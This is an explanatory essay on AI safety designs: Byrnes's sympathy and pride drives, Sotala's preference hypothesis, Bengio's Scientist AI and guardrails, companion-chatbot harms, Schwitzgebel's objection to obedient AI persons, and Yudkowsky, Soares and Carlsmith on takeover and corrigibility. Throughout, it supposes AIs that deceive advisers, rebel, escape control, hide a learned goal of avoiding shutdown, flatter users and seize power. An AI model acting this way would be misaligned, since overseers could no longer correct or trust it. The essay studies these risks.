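Fitting the rails scores higher than leaving him alone if 4w + 5 > 5.5, so w must be above 0.125. It scores higher than sedating him if 4w + 5 > 10w − 5, so w must be below about 1.67. With weaker sympathy the machine neglects him by leaving him alone, and with stronger sympathy it forces happiness on him by sedating him. Nobody knows the real weights, or whether a machine's learned motives would add together like this.

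The balance can also change with the number of people affected. Suppose the machine has to make one choice for two widowers, and welfare doubles while pride stays the same. With w = 1, the rails now score 8 + 5 = 13 and sedation scores 20 − 5 = 15, so the machine would override both men's wishes, even though it would respect the wishes of one man alone. To prevent this, its shame would have to grow with the number of people it wronged. Human shame may be a poor model for this, since few people would feel a thousand times worse about deceiving a thousand people than about deceiving one.

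### Whom the machine would care about

A machine's sympathy doesn't help people it fails to recognise as people. Byrnes worries about this error and its opposite, in which the machine spends resources on the happiness of teddy bears. He thinks humans have inborn detectors for faces, voices, ways of walking and soft touch. These reliably pick out our families and ignore bacteria, but people disagree about whether bees warrant sympathy.

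Programmers could build similar detectors, but people can also avoid sympathy by looking away, like the car seller who hurries a nervous buyer off. Byrnes thinks the more unbearable another person's distress is, the more tempting it is to shut that person out. A machine with a stronger Sympathy Reward might therefore be more inclined to ignore suffering it can't easily relieve.

He is inclined to make the machine care about people but not directly about animals, so it would treat animals as well as people want. He adds that people mostly want animals treated well when this requires no sacrifice. But it often does require sacrifice, and a machine built this way would have no reason of its own to object to factory farming.

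A commenter raised the subtler problem that a machine might care about everyone, but so little about distant people that it would sacrifice them for those nearby, as a system devoted to one country's security might. How quickly concern fades makes a large difference. If it falls with the square of distance, someone ten times as far away gets a hundredth of the weight, and if it falls with the fourth power, a ten-thousandth. The distance could be ideological as well as geographic.

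### Decency when nobody can punish its absence

Byrnes went back and forth for a long time over whether human decency depends on the risk of being caught. He presents the problem as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist on his shoulders.

The pessimist starts from the theory that people mostly seek prestige. A superintelligence that wanted admiration could brainwash us into adoring it, then alter our brains so that we could adore it even more. Byrnes is unusually scrupulous about honesty, and when he is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. A far more powerful machine could think of lies that nobody could discover, so imagining being caught would no longer restrain it.

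The optimist replies that approval also produces pride, which does not depend on being seen. The pessimist answers that pride must be regularly reinforced by real praise and blame, since people start to think and act badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample, because he held great power in Singapore for thirty years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. The optimist adds that if people do need occasional correction to stay decent, programmers might find the mechanism behind that need and adjust it.

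Byrnes then examines his own motives. He worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, yet he will happily annoy people by disagreeing with them in public, as long as he is confident he's right. He infers that his real fear is of failing to be honest and correct. He concludes that some virtues can survive an extreme imbalance of power only if they develop in the right way.

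The evidence for this is thin. One person's account of his own motives cannot show what he would do with absolute power, and Lee still had to win elections. A commenter suggested that even Byrnes's confidence in public arguments may come from expecting others to agree eventually. Hinton's example of mothers and babies is better evidence, but maternal care may work very differently from pride in being honest.

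Byrnes warns that fear of being caught is no substitute for sympathy and pride, because a ruthless machine that hated risk would wait until it had a very good plan. A commenter disagreed, citing a proposal by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley for risk-averse AIs. Such an AI would prefer a small guaranteed payment to a gamble on taking over the world, so people could buy its cooperation cheaply whatever its other goals were, even if it had no sympathy or pride.

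Byrnes replied by imagining that people ask this machine how to stop a rogue AI. If it wants the guaranteed reward, it will give whatever advice sounds best, whether or not the advice works. Honest advice benefits the machine only if people follow it, so it would rather rebel unless it is more likely to be believed than to rebel successfully. The commenter accepted that this was a flaw but proposed letting the machine act without waiting for human approval. Byrnes answered that people would then have released the thing they were trying to contain.

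### Whether goals wear down virtues

Even a machine with both motives might change over time. AI safety researchers use the phrase "nearest unblocked strategy" for cases where a rule forbids a plan and the system finds a similar one that the rule doesn't cover. The machine that looks after the widower might be too proud to sedate him against his will. But it could recommend slightly stronger pills to him and everyone else each year, never breaking a norm, until people thought permanent sedation was normal.

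Byrnes's pessimist fears that goals will always win in this way, because a goal stays fixed while a virtue depends on opinions that the machine can influence. The optimist replies that this assumes the machine's virtuous side is stupid. A machine that took pride in respecting people would notice where the pills were leading and object. A single superintelligence could look ahead, unlike human culture, which drifts without anyone planning it.

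The pessimist accuses the optimist of inconsistency, since virtues were supposed to be safe because they did not aim at future results. The optimist answers that people see their lives as stories that include both being decent now and helping to bring about a good future. That answer is vague, as the pessimist complains, and does not settle what happens when the two conflict.

The optimist's best argument is that there should be a range of strengths at which sympathy affects what the machine does without overriding everything else, since overwhelming sympathy would make it force bliss on everyone and negligible sympathy would have no effect. Byrnes's pessimist concedes the point but notes that it isn't airtight, and the made-up example shows how it can fail. If the rails improved the widower's welfare by only 1 and sedation improved it by 100, w would have to be above 0.5 for the rails to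 score higher than leaving him alone, but below about 0.1 for them to score higher than sedation, so no value of w would work. A more capable machine could presumably offer more intense pleasures, so a workable range that existed at first might disappear as the machine improved.

Byrnes concludes that the problem can be solved in principle but that a machine could still get the balance wrong. He also describes a dilemma over how long people should keep correcting the machine's sense of right and wrong. If they continue, new technology will eventually create situations where pleasing the correctors is no longer the same as doing what they meant. If they stop, the machine's old reactions may lose their meaning as the world changes and the machine learns more. He leans towards continuing the corrections because human values already develop that way.

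### Two routes to pride in honesty

Pride protects people only if an AI is proud of the right things. Byrnes describes two ways someone might become proud of knowing about wine. In the "person-first" case, Bob's friends admire wine experts, so he becomes one to impress them. In the "desire-first" case, Bob loves wine, comes to admire other people who love it, and then enjoys being the kind of person they would admire.

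The person-first route looks easier to build, since programmers could choose whose approval the machine wants. But if they chose a man called Hugh, the machine would learn from occasions when Hugh showed approval, not all of which involved honesty. It would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because Hugh reacts immediately to how it comes across.

Byrnes therefore prefers the desire-first route. He would make the machine dislike being confused and delight in understanding. It might then admire clear thinkers and take pride in sharing what it worked out. He believes he became so scrupulous this way himself, and admits that the idea may appeal to him partly because it is familiar. He has not yet resolved exactly how a private pleasure in understanding turns into honesty towards other people.

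That missing step is a serious weakness, because someone can hate being confused and still deceive others. A good poker player, for example, badly wants to know what cards everyone else holds and is proud of her bluffs. Byrnes's pessimist calls the scheme a terrifying Rube Goldberg machine, an absurdly complicated device for a simple job. His optimist sees it as a sign that researchers may find a simpler and more general method once they understand why it works in people.

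If it did work, the result would be what Byrnes calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It would read everything but act only by telling people its conclusions about the danger from other AIs and how people could respond. It would do this badly if it cared too little about the future, and might escape and act on its own conclusions if it cared too much. People might also ignore good advice. Byrnes has no real remedy for that, though the AI might earn trust by first being right about other things.

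### Three ingredients

To build the machine, programmers would need three things:

1. **Labelled concepts of human feelings.** The reward function has to detect when the machine is thinking about someone's joy or anger. The machine could have similar emotions and recognise them in others. Alternatively, it could learn about emotions by watching people, and programmers could then search its network for the concepts and label them. Byrnes leans towards labelling. He thinks a third option, writing the concepts by hand, probably makes no sense, because most of what matters about an emotion is its connections to everything else.
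2. **Attention to people.** The machine has to use those concepts when it meets or thinks about someone. Detectors for faces and speech could trigger this, and a small reward for paying attention to people would help.
3. **A link from those thoughts to reward.** Watching videos of people could trigger Sympathy Reward. Approval Reward needs live conversation, because the other person has to be reacting to the machine itself. Programmers could use software that recognises particular people to decide whose approval counts.

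Nobody has built any of this. Byrnes has not published working code for the drives or tested them in even a simple agent, and he describes his ideas as very far short of a finished plan. A complete model of human emotions would make the first ingredient much easier, but nobody has one. He next hopes to study why people's personalities differ, such as why some people care much more than others about truth or about other people's wishes. If inborn differences in the strength of drives explain much of this, studying them might help researchers choose settings for a machine.

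### Kaj Sotala's preference fulfilment hypothesis

Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI safety, thinks a capable AI might acquire most of this machinery anyway. In *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* (2023), he proposes that people have a drive to see those they care about get what they want. For example, he had no interest in dolls, but it made him happy to imagine a friend who collected them enjoying a new one.

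Sotala thinks this drive adds one small piece to an ability people use constantly, which is predicting what others want. Two people carrying a table usually know without speaking who should take which end, because each can predict what the other would agree to. A servant who hates his master makes similar predictions to avoid punishment. Someone who cares about another person also finds it rewarding when that person's wishes come true. An AI that follows instructions well must already predict what people want, so on this view, making AI more capable would also provide most of what it needs to be kind.

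The hypothesis has an advantage over sympathy alone because it concerns what people want, not just how they feel. The widower doesn't want to be sedated, so a machine with this drive would have a reason not to sedate him, even if sedation would make him blissful. But unless the machine also respected his wish to keep his own preferences, it might replace them with ones that were easier to satisfy.

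Sotala discusses several difficulties himself. People may understand one another partly because their brains are alike, although he notes that language models seem to understand people fairly well without human brains. People also override the wishes of young children and some mentally ill people, and cultures disagree about when that is right. Finally, a machine might become attached to one person or group, as a small child does to its parents, and impose their wishes on everybody else, so it would matter a great deal who built it.

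In a comment on the post, Byrnes replied that the same argument would work for almost any goal. For example, a capable AI will also understand "not killing everyone", so programmers would need to add only the small piece that makes it care. He thinks that piece is the hard part, because programmers would have to identify which of the machine's thoughts are simulations of other people's wishes. They would also have to make it handle difficult cases, such as someone who is drunk or has been brainwashed, as a person would.

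Sotala answered that predicting and satisfying wishes may be much simpler to describe than a specific concept such as not killing everyone. Since networks learned language surprisingly easily once they had enough data, he thought they might learn this too. Byrnes agreed that a large network probably already contains such a concept, but said this doesn't show which reward function would make the network act on it. Sotala said he didn't know either, and hoped that research like Byrnes's might one day lead to an answer.

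## The case against modelling AI on people

Byrnes hopes to copy compassion and pride but leave out spite. Some researchers would rather not model machines on people at all. A machine modelled on people might want what people want, including survival and power, and might repeat their mistakes. Even a machine that did neither might win its users' affection without returning it. A design that addresses one of these objections may not address the others.

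### Human drives in a more capable machine

People sometimes lie and cheat to get what they want. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI with human-like agency, meaning the ability to change the world in pursuit of goals, could reproduce and amplify this behaviour. Even an ordinary wish to stay alive, or ordinary moral flaws, could be a serious danger in a system that runs as many copies, which share information far faster than people can talk.

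A language model learns from the writing of almost every kind of person, and the text it is given can lead it to imitate any of them. Developers try to make it imitate someone kind, but they cannot foresee every situation. An AI that allocated kidneys and had learned from both honest and corrupt doctors would have to behave like the honest ones every time, including when a rich family offered a bribe.

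This seems to conflict with Cohen and Hutter's argument that a good imitator of people would probably not cause human extinction, even though Michael Cohen is an author of both papers. The conflict arises partly because Cohen and Hutter had in mind a system that closely resembles people, whereas Bengio and colleagues point out that a model trained on nearly everyone's writing, with software tools and many copies of itself, may not stay within human abilities.

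Human writing also contains generosity and remorse, so the worry depends on the idea that one powerful system acting on the wrong motives might do damage that many kind ones could not undo.

A machine without human drives could still be unsafe, because one that learned only from rewards could develop dangerous aims of its own. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a bear cub that does tricks for fish but can take the fish once it is fully grown. A capable machine might likewise seize control of the computer that records its rewards, and then try to stop anyone from switching it off. They therefore propose building AI that neither imitates people nor has goals of its own.

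### A system that only explains and predicts

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues call their proposal Scientist AI. In an overview for LawZero, the Montreal organisation developing the system, they say that dangerous agency needs intelligence, goals and ways to act on the world. They want to pursue intelligence while limiting the other two.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe the design in detail. In a hospital, it might work like this:

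1. The system relabels its data. A doctor's note that a patient missed three appointments becomes "the doctor wrote that the patient missed three appointments". Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts.
2. Whether the patient really missed them becomes an open question, which the system uses to help explain why the doctor wrote the note.
3. A component called the Explainer suggests other statements that might account for the evidence, such as a fault in the booking software.
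4. The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is and combines the estimates into an answer, which is always a probability.
5. Separate code, the guardrail, checks whether releasing the answer would be too dangerous.

A made-up example shows how this differs from imitation. An article claims that a drug prevents kidney rejection. Before reading it, the system gives the claim a 50% chance. The author would have written the article with 90% probability if the claim were true, and with 60% probability if it were false, because the manufacturer paid him. By Bayes' rule,

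P(true | article) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6.

A model that imitated such articles would output the claim that the drug works, whereas the Predictor should assign that claim a probability of 60%. Similarly, the Predictor should treat a story in which a robot begs not to be switched off as evidence that somebody wrote such a story, and explain the robot's plea rather than learn to make similar pleas itself.

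Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor "disinterested" because they want it to have no stake in the effects of its answers. It is trained on a fixed set of data, and developers must not reward it, or choose between versions of it, based on what happened after people used its answers. This rule matters because even a desire for accuracy could be dangerous. An AI could improve its predictions by making the world more predictable. If the Predictor predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. The Predictor can forecast that effect, but its training doesn't reward it for causing a bank run.

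They also offer a mathematical bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

If randomly generated Predictors were sorted into groups whose members fit the training target about equally well, R would be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

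The bound follows easily from these definitions, so the argument depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a major deception needs many coordinated errors, all consistent with the same cover story. They expect C to be modest because nothing in training encourages such a pattern. This is persuasive if a conspiracy would have to arise by luck, but less so if something that training rewards, such as skill at predicting schemers, also makes scheming more likely. Bengio and colleagues allow for such accidental links but have no measurements showing that they are weak.

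The design is still far from a working product. The 2026 paper lists what the relabelling step must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. On 27 July 2026, LawZero announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero called essential to training and evaluating core components at scale (LawZero, 2026).

### When a predictor becomes part of an agent

Suppose a hospital writes a short program that queries the Predictor for the action that would most improve reported transplant survival, carries out that action, feeds back the result and repeats the process. Together, the program and the Predictor pursue a goal, even if the Predictor has none of its own. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent in this way, on purpose or by accident.

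The risks of an AI system can depend as much on the program around the model as on the model itself. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rank systems by how much control people give up. At the lowest level, a program prints the model's output. At higher levels, the model chooses which tools to use, then decides whether to keep going. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. The same model could be used at any of these levels. Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people grow with each step, and that developers should stop short of the highest level.

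Scientist AI's defence is the guardrail, which asks the Predictor how much an answer would raise the odds of some specified harm. It releases the answer only if

ln [odds of harm if released / odds of harm if withheld] < α,

where α is a limit that people set. If α is 1, the guardrail blocks any answer that would multiply the odds by more than about 2.7. But ten answers that each double the odds would all pass, and together they could multiply the odds by about 1,000. Bengio and colleagues therefore set another limit for the whole series of answers. They have to assume that an honest Predictor would meet it, because checking answers one at a time does not guarantee that.

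The guardrail also treats withholding an answer as the safe choice, which suits a question about explosives better than an urgent one about a donated kidney. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where withholding an answer is risky need separate analysis.

Bengio and colleagues say explicitly that their guarantees do not cover agents built on top of the Predictor, so the objection does not refute their claim. It refutes only the broader claim that prediction is safe however people use it. The design would still have an advantage over an agent that had absorbed its aims from human text, because anyone could learn the goal of the hospital's program by reading the line where it is written.

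### Copying human weaknesses

A machine without selfish drives could still think badly in the ways people do. In *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) see little point in reproducing human intelligence when there are already plenty of humans. They also consider human intelligence a poor standard, because people have recognised some problems for generations without solving them. Many of these problems are moral or political, such as how to live together in peace. Dietrich and colleagues ask whether a society that stopped enthusiastically following immoral leaders would still be recognisably human.

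Dietrich and colleagues would have developers study where human thinking fails and build machines that compensate. Autopilots are valuable because they monitor flights more closely than most pilots and detect problems sooner. People also hold on to beliefs despite contrary evidence, and Dietrich and colleagues write that AIs can help with such biases "precisely to the extent that they are not like us".

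An AI that reasons like people is less useful for checking their work. Suppose a doctor misses 10% of the errors in patients' records. An AI that reasons exactly as she does will miss the same ones, so having it check her work won't catch any of them. If the AI also misses 10% but its mistakes are unrelated to hers, only 1% of the errors will get past both. Even an AI that missed 20% would cut the total to 2%, as long as its mistakes were unrelated to hers.

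Machines also lack some of the ordinary causes that lead people to choose inconsistently between kidney patients. Mitchell and colleagues note that mood, hunger and lack of sleep do not affect AI agents. But they add that agents built on language models are inconsistent in other ways and pass on biases from the human text they were trained on.

This conflicts with the earlier argument for human-like reasoning, that people can more easily predict and catch mistakes like their own. The best choice probably depends on the job. A doctor needs to follow the reasoning of a system that decides who gets a kidney. If the system only checks her decisions, unfamiliar reasoning is an advantage because she can investigate a surprising warning before acting on it, though she may still struggle to understand it. Dietrich and colleagues make this point about AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes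 of proteins. It finds patterns that people cannot see, and for the same reason it cannot explain them in terms people understand.

Moral failings are harder to correct than failures of attention, because later events rarely show who was right. An AI could still point out that a transplant committee had excused missed appointments for patients who resembled its members but not for others. Most members would want to know that, whatever their moral views. An AI that replaced the committee's values with better ones would need some other way to show that they were better.

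Dietrich and colleagues object to copying human intelligence, but they would keep something like human fellow feeling. They want machines to be good team players that understand what others think, care about others' goals and know when to ask for help. They credit a referee with the example of search-and-rescue dogs, which work well with people without thinking as people do.

### Machines that seem to care

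A machine can cause harm through the impression it makes, regardless of its aims or how well it reasons. In *We mustn't let AI hack our empathy circuits* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, warns about what he calls seemingly conscious AI. He takes his examples from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where one bot called its forgetfulness embarrassing and another appeared to agonise over whether to rebel against a person who made it write fake reviews.

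Suleyman thinks that chatbots that seem conscious have no inner life. People write "I decided", so a model trained on their writing does too. Developers strengthen the illusion with emotional language, long-term memory and personalities that encourage trust. Suleyman fears that many users will believe the machines are suffering and campaign for their rights, and that society will split over the issue. He wants developers to remove the illusion deliberately and ensure that a system never says it suffers. He also thinks the law should give AI systems no more rights than a laptop.

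Suleyman's rule would protect people from a false belief, but it would also remove a possible source of evidence, because a machine trained to deny having feelings will deny them whether or not it has any. The rule therefore makes sense only if he is right that machines have no feelings, and he asserts this more confidently than the science of consciousness justifies.

The harm to users is easier to establish. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) groups together the harms that AI can do only because people have emotions. A system can misread the feelings of some groups more than others. It can gradually change what a person cares about, until her reactions reflect the system more than her own history. It can also damage relationships.

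Suppose a machine that looks after a widower talks to him every evening. It remembers his wife's name, never gets bored and always takes his side. After a year he has stopped ringing his daughter, who sometimes argues with him. No single conversation did any harm, so testing one reply at a time would not reveal the problem. His affection is real, but the machine has no stake in the friendship. The harm also extends to his daughter, who never used the product.

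Ifländer and colleagues cite research in which people who consulted flattering chatbots became more certain that they were right and less willing to resolve a quarrel. They also cite a study of users who had come to harm, in which chatbots flattered or agreed too readily in more than 70% of messages. Because the study included only such users, it cannot show how common this harm is.

Crable's scheduling program hurt sicker patients because it gave their suffering no weight, and it would have hurt them just as much if it had communicated only in spreadsheets. The companion instead hurts the widower through the affection it inspires, so a colder manner might protect him. A companion that truly aimed at his good could still hurt him this way, although it would have a reason to suggest that he ring his daughter. The worst case combines the two harms, as when a machine that sounds devoted uses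 his trust to sell him things he does not need.

Lawmakers have started by regulating AI that appears to care about its users. According to MINT Research's *Regulation and AI Governance* (2026), New York has required AI companions since November 2025 to tell users that they are talking to software, at the start and every three hours afterwards. Companions must also detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. A California law in force since January 2026 adds protections for children. China's rules cover sustained emotional interaction but not customer-service bots, and violations that harm someone's life or health can bring fines of up to 200,000 yuan.

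Reminding users every three hours that they are talking to a machine may help those who have forgotten. It will probably do less for a widower who already knows this and prefers a machine companion.

### A servant without self-respect

In *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) objects to human-like servants for the machines' sake. He considers AI systems that are persons, meaning they matter morally about as much as people do. They might, for example, be able to suffer, reason and plan their lives. He argues that nobody should design such beings to always share human goals and never act against human interests.

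Schwitzgebel's main example is Klara, the "Artificial Friend" in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Klara has human-like intelligence and emotions, and her makers designed her to devote herself entirely to a girl, Josie. She would gladly die to make Josie's life slightly better. Nobody in the story suffers from this, and Klara is happy. He still calls her creation an atrocity, because her makers gave her the intelligence to see that she matters as much as Josie but not the capacity to feel it.

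He gives three arguments that self-respect is valuable in itself. First, he finds it intuitive that the world would be better if Klara came to recognise her own worth and nothing else changed. Second, a person who respected everyone except herself would be making an odd exception, since she has every quality that earns the others respect. Third, Kantian ethics, Aristotle and the major monotheistic religions all value self-respect. He admits that these arguments are unlikely to persuade a classical utilitarian, who would see a world full of delighted servants as a great success.

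People often choose to serve others, but Klara cannot make a comparable choice because her makers decided for her in advance. Schwitzgebel describes a colleague at his university who has cleaned up the student cafeteria since the 1980s and enjoys it. The job suits the cleaner's own interests, and he does not have to regard those interests as less important than anyone else's.

Schwitzgebel's objection is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants a human-like but obedient machine, and it would apply more strongly the more the machine resembled a person. Hinton's artificial mothers would care more about us than about themselves. LeCun wants submission built in, and the USC group wants vulnerable machines that may have feelings. Giving a machine self-respect would answer the objection, but the machine would then have to be free to refuse us and, if we oppressed it badly enough, to rebel. Schwitzgebel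 accepts this even though he takes seriously the risk that AI could cause human extinction.

A self-respecting AI might accept correction for the same reason a newly qualified surgeon accepts supervision: nobody yet knows how good she is. She can accept it without thinking that she matters less than her supervisor. But the surgeon can resign, and her supervision is temporary, so developers who want a machine to accept correction permanently, whatever happens to it, cannot rely on this comparison.

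Developers could avoid the problem by not making the machine a person. Scientist AI, if it worked, would have no goals to subordinate to ours, and the question of self-respect does not arise for the kidney formula. But developers may not know whether they have made a person. Suleyman is sure that present systems have no inner life, while Schwitzgebel thinks that even a century may be too short to settle which machines are persons. If Schwitzgebel is right, the cautious course is to avoid building machines that are human-like enough to raise the question and then training them to obey.

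### Whether developers can avoid human-likeness

All these arguments assume that developers can choose whether to model AI on people, but with language models they may have less choice than the critics suppose. Bengio and colleagues themselves consider it plausible that these models pick up human drives from the text they imitate. A developer who wants a general assistant without human traits would have to remove them after training, with no reliable way to find them all.

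This reply is weaker for specialised systems. AlphaFold learned from proteins and the kidney formula came from survival records, so neither had a human personality to remove. Dietrich and colleagues doubt that even language models share our world, and describe GPT-3, a model from 2020, as dealing only in correlations between words. They may be right about what such models understand, but a model that imitates a frightened person's attempts to stay alive could be dangerous even if it understands nothing about fear.

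Scientist AI is an attempt to retain human knowledge without copying human goals, but it too has to learn mostly from human writing. Bengio and colleagues assume that the Predictor can explain that writing more easily through facts about the world than by mimicking the writers, but they say this still needs testing. Their short-term plan departs even less from human-likeness because it further trains an existing frontier model as a guardrail, and the guardrail could inherit human traits from that model.

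Changing how a model talks is much easier than changing the goals it has learned. Suleyman's rules could stop a companion from telling the widower that it is lonely, which might be good for him. But if the model had also learned a goal of avoiding being switched off, it would learn under the same rules not to mention that goal.

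## Whether safe AI needs human-like motives

A language model that had learned to resist shutdown would have a goal that people recognise from their own lives. But a machine might also reason as well as people do and have a goal that no person has ever had. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI expect current methods to produce machines with such unfamiliar goals. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligent machine of this kind would cause human extinction.

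Joe Carlsmith replies in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that an AI can have very strange motives and still be safe. Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined the AI company Anthropic soon after writing the essay. He calls a motive human-like if it uses human concepts. By that standard, an AI that wanted only paperclips would have a human-like motive, as long as it meant by "paperclip" what people mean. So a safe AI might need to share people's goals, or only their concepts.

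### The argument in four steps

Carlsmith reconstructs the book's central argument like this:

1. Current methods, or anything like them, will produce AIs with a complex tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards in training.
2. What such an AI wants most is a world that people would consider almost worthless.
3. A superintelligent AI of this kind will be able to take over the world and reshape it to get what it wants most.
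4. So if people build superintelligent AI with these methods, it will take over and create a world that is almost worthless to them.

Yudkowsky and Soares make similar claims on the book's website. *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?* describes how training gives Sable, a fictional AI in the book, habits such as never wasting a scarce resource, and how these grow into preferences that are "weird" and not very human-like. For the second step, they argue in *Resources for Chapter 5* that people are hardly ever the most efficient solution to a problem, and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly. Soares told the Clearer Thinking podcast that people tend to die "as a side effect" when an indifferent AI uses the world's resources for its own ends. The third step appears in *The Problem*, a MIRI statement that predicts AI will soon go from human-level ability to far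 surpassing people in everything, including military skill.

Carlsmith is unsure about the first step. Evolution could not make early humans want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of genes. A language model, by contrast, learns what "honest" and "helpful" mean early in its training, so later training can use those concepts to shape its motives. He also thinks that if a chatbot's bad behaviour counts as evidence of strange drives, its good behaviour in unfamiliar situations should count as evidence against them.

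A commenter on the essay answered that Yudkowsky and Soares were pessimistic before any of this behaviour appeared, and that they can learn little from good behaviour so far, because a machine that wanted only reward would behave well as long as it couldn't escape control. Carlsmith finds it quite plausible that today's systems have strange motives, so he spends most of his essay on what would follow if they do.

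### What slightly wrong values would cost

The second step grew out of an older idea called value fragility, the claim that a very powerful system pursuing slightly wrong values would produce a world almost worthless to people. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares recall a 2009 example of a superintelligence with every human value except a liking for novelty. It works out the best possible day and repeats it forever.

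A made-up example shows what the idea does and doesn't prove. Suppose a machine divides ten units of resources between comfort, x, and novelty, y, and people value the result at √(xy). The table shows how the machine would divide the resources to maximise different scores.

| What the machine maximises | Comfort | Novelty | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| √(xy), exactly what people value | 5 | 5 | 5 |
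| 0.6 ln x + 0.4 ln y | 6 | 4 | 4.9 |
| 0.9 ln x + 0.1 ln y | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.9x + 0.1y | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| x | 10 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the machine stops shifting resources when one more unit would add the same amount to its score on either side. That happens when 0.9/x = 0.1/y, so x is nine times y. People get √(9 × 1) = 3, 40% less than the best they could have had. The machine in the last row gives no weight to novelty, so people get 0. Even with 1,000 units they would get 0, while the 9-to-1 machine would give them 300 out of a possible 500.

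Leaving out one essential value can ruin everything, but giving it too little weight may do much less harm. The fourth row shows, however, that too little weight can have the same effect as leaving the value out. That machine values novelty, but each unit of comfort adds nine times as much to its score as a unit of novelty, so it never chooses any novelty. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly deny that an AI with partly human values would give people part of what they want.

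The result also depends on two assumptions: that comfort is worthless without novelty, and that the machine controls everything. If people valued x + y instead, even the comfort-only machine would give them 10, the best possible. If people had already chosen an even split and the machine could move only one unit, they would still get √(6 × 4), or 4.9. Wrong values do the most damage when nobody can limit or reverse what the machine does.

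Some people hope that a machine with millions of odd preferences would care about humans a little, and leave them a billionth of the universe. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that there are many ways to care a little, and most are bad. They illustrate this with examples that they don't intend as predictions. A machine might grant every wish until someone wished for humanity's destruction, or hold people to the moral views of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might also edit people to suit its other preferences, just as people who love nature might get rid of parasites that eat animals alive.

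Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals to the extreme would end badly, though he thinks nobody has worked out the theory rigorously. He lists exceptions, such as a system that cares at least somewhat about how things go by other people's standards. He notes that the usual reasons for expecting a bad outcome also apply to people. Two friends who agree about almost everything might want very different worlds if each could redesign the universe. Human-like values would therefore not be enough to make a machine, or a person, safe as an absolute ruler.

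### Sovereign and corrigible systems

Yudkowsky calls an AI "sovereign" if it wants exactly what people would want after ideal reflection, so that they could let it run the universe without correcting it. Carlsmith thinks developers should not try to build one. A sovereign AI would take over the world even if its values were perfect, because leaving fallible people in charge would produce worse results by its own standards. Carlsmith instead wants AI that follows instructions safely and helps people decide what to do next.

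This is close to corrigible AI, but "corrigible" has several meanings. In a December 2025 talk, Carlsmith distinguished an AI that lets people correct it and shut it down from one that obeys like a perfect butler. He prefers something like a conscientious objector, which would refuse an abhorrent order but not resist retraining afterwards. That might answer part of Schwitzgebel's objection to servants without self-respect, although a human objector can refuse the retraining too.

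Carlsmith's criticism of the book is partly unfair. He thinks it inherits the assumption that an AI's values must be exactly right. But in a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the values don't have to be perfect, and that it matters much more whether an AI will let people fix their mistakes. Yudkowsky has also said that the book doesn't rely heavily on cases where an AI's values are almost right, because current technology is too crude to get that close. When someone at the talk suggested that Carlsmith was attacking a weak version of their view, he admitted that he had been "playing fast and loose" with it. In a note added to the transcript, he acknowledged that Yudkowsky and Soares have also proposed corrigible AI as the near-term goal.

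The two sides therefore agree more than the book's title suggests. In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that even in the most optimistic case, developers would have to improve an AI's preferences step by step. Their main disagreement with Carlsmith is over whether a strange but capable machine would let developers do this.

### Safety from refusing harmful actions

Carlsmith argues that safety can come from what a system refuses to do, whatever it wants in the long run. Suppose an AI system that allocates kidneys could falsify one record today to avoid having to falsify five next year. A system that wanted as few lies as possible would falsify the record, but one that refuses to lie would not, because falsifying it is a lie regardless of how many later lies it prevents. The refusal concerns the current action rather than a future outcome, so the system gains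 nothing by seizing power to carry it out.

Such a system could still work towards long-term results if someone told it to. An owner might ask it to make as much money as possible over ten years without breaking the law or resisting shutdown. It would pursue the money to follow the instruction, which also includes the limits.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a complex mix of preferences to contain at least one that is open-ended, so that the AI could always use a little more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that an interest in more power does not settle whether an AI will try to take it. The AI must also consider the risk of failure and any reluctance it has about the act itself. In a simple made-up model, it attempts a takeover only if

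p × gain − (1 − p) × loss − reluctance > 0,

where p is its chance of success. If the gain is 10, the loss from failing is 20 and the reluctance is 5, it will try only if p is above about 83%. If the reluctance is more than 10, it will not try even when success is certain. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly have in mind an AI for which p is close to 1. Carlsmith is thinking mainly of earlier systems, which people could still stop.

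Another option is to give the AI some of what it wants. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that a strange preference that takes few resources to satisfy is dangerous only when escaping control is the best way to satisfy it. It compares such preferences to hunger, which rarely drives people to crime where food is cheap. This would not work for the open-ended preference that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, because no amount would be enough.

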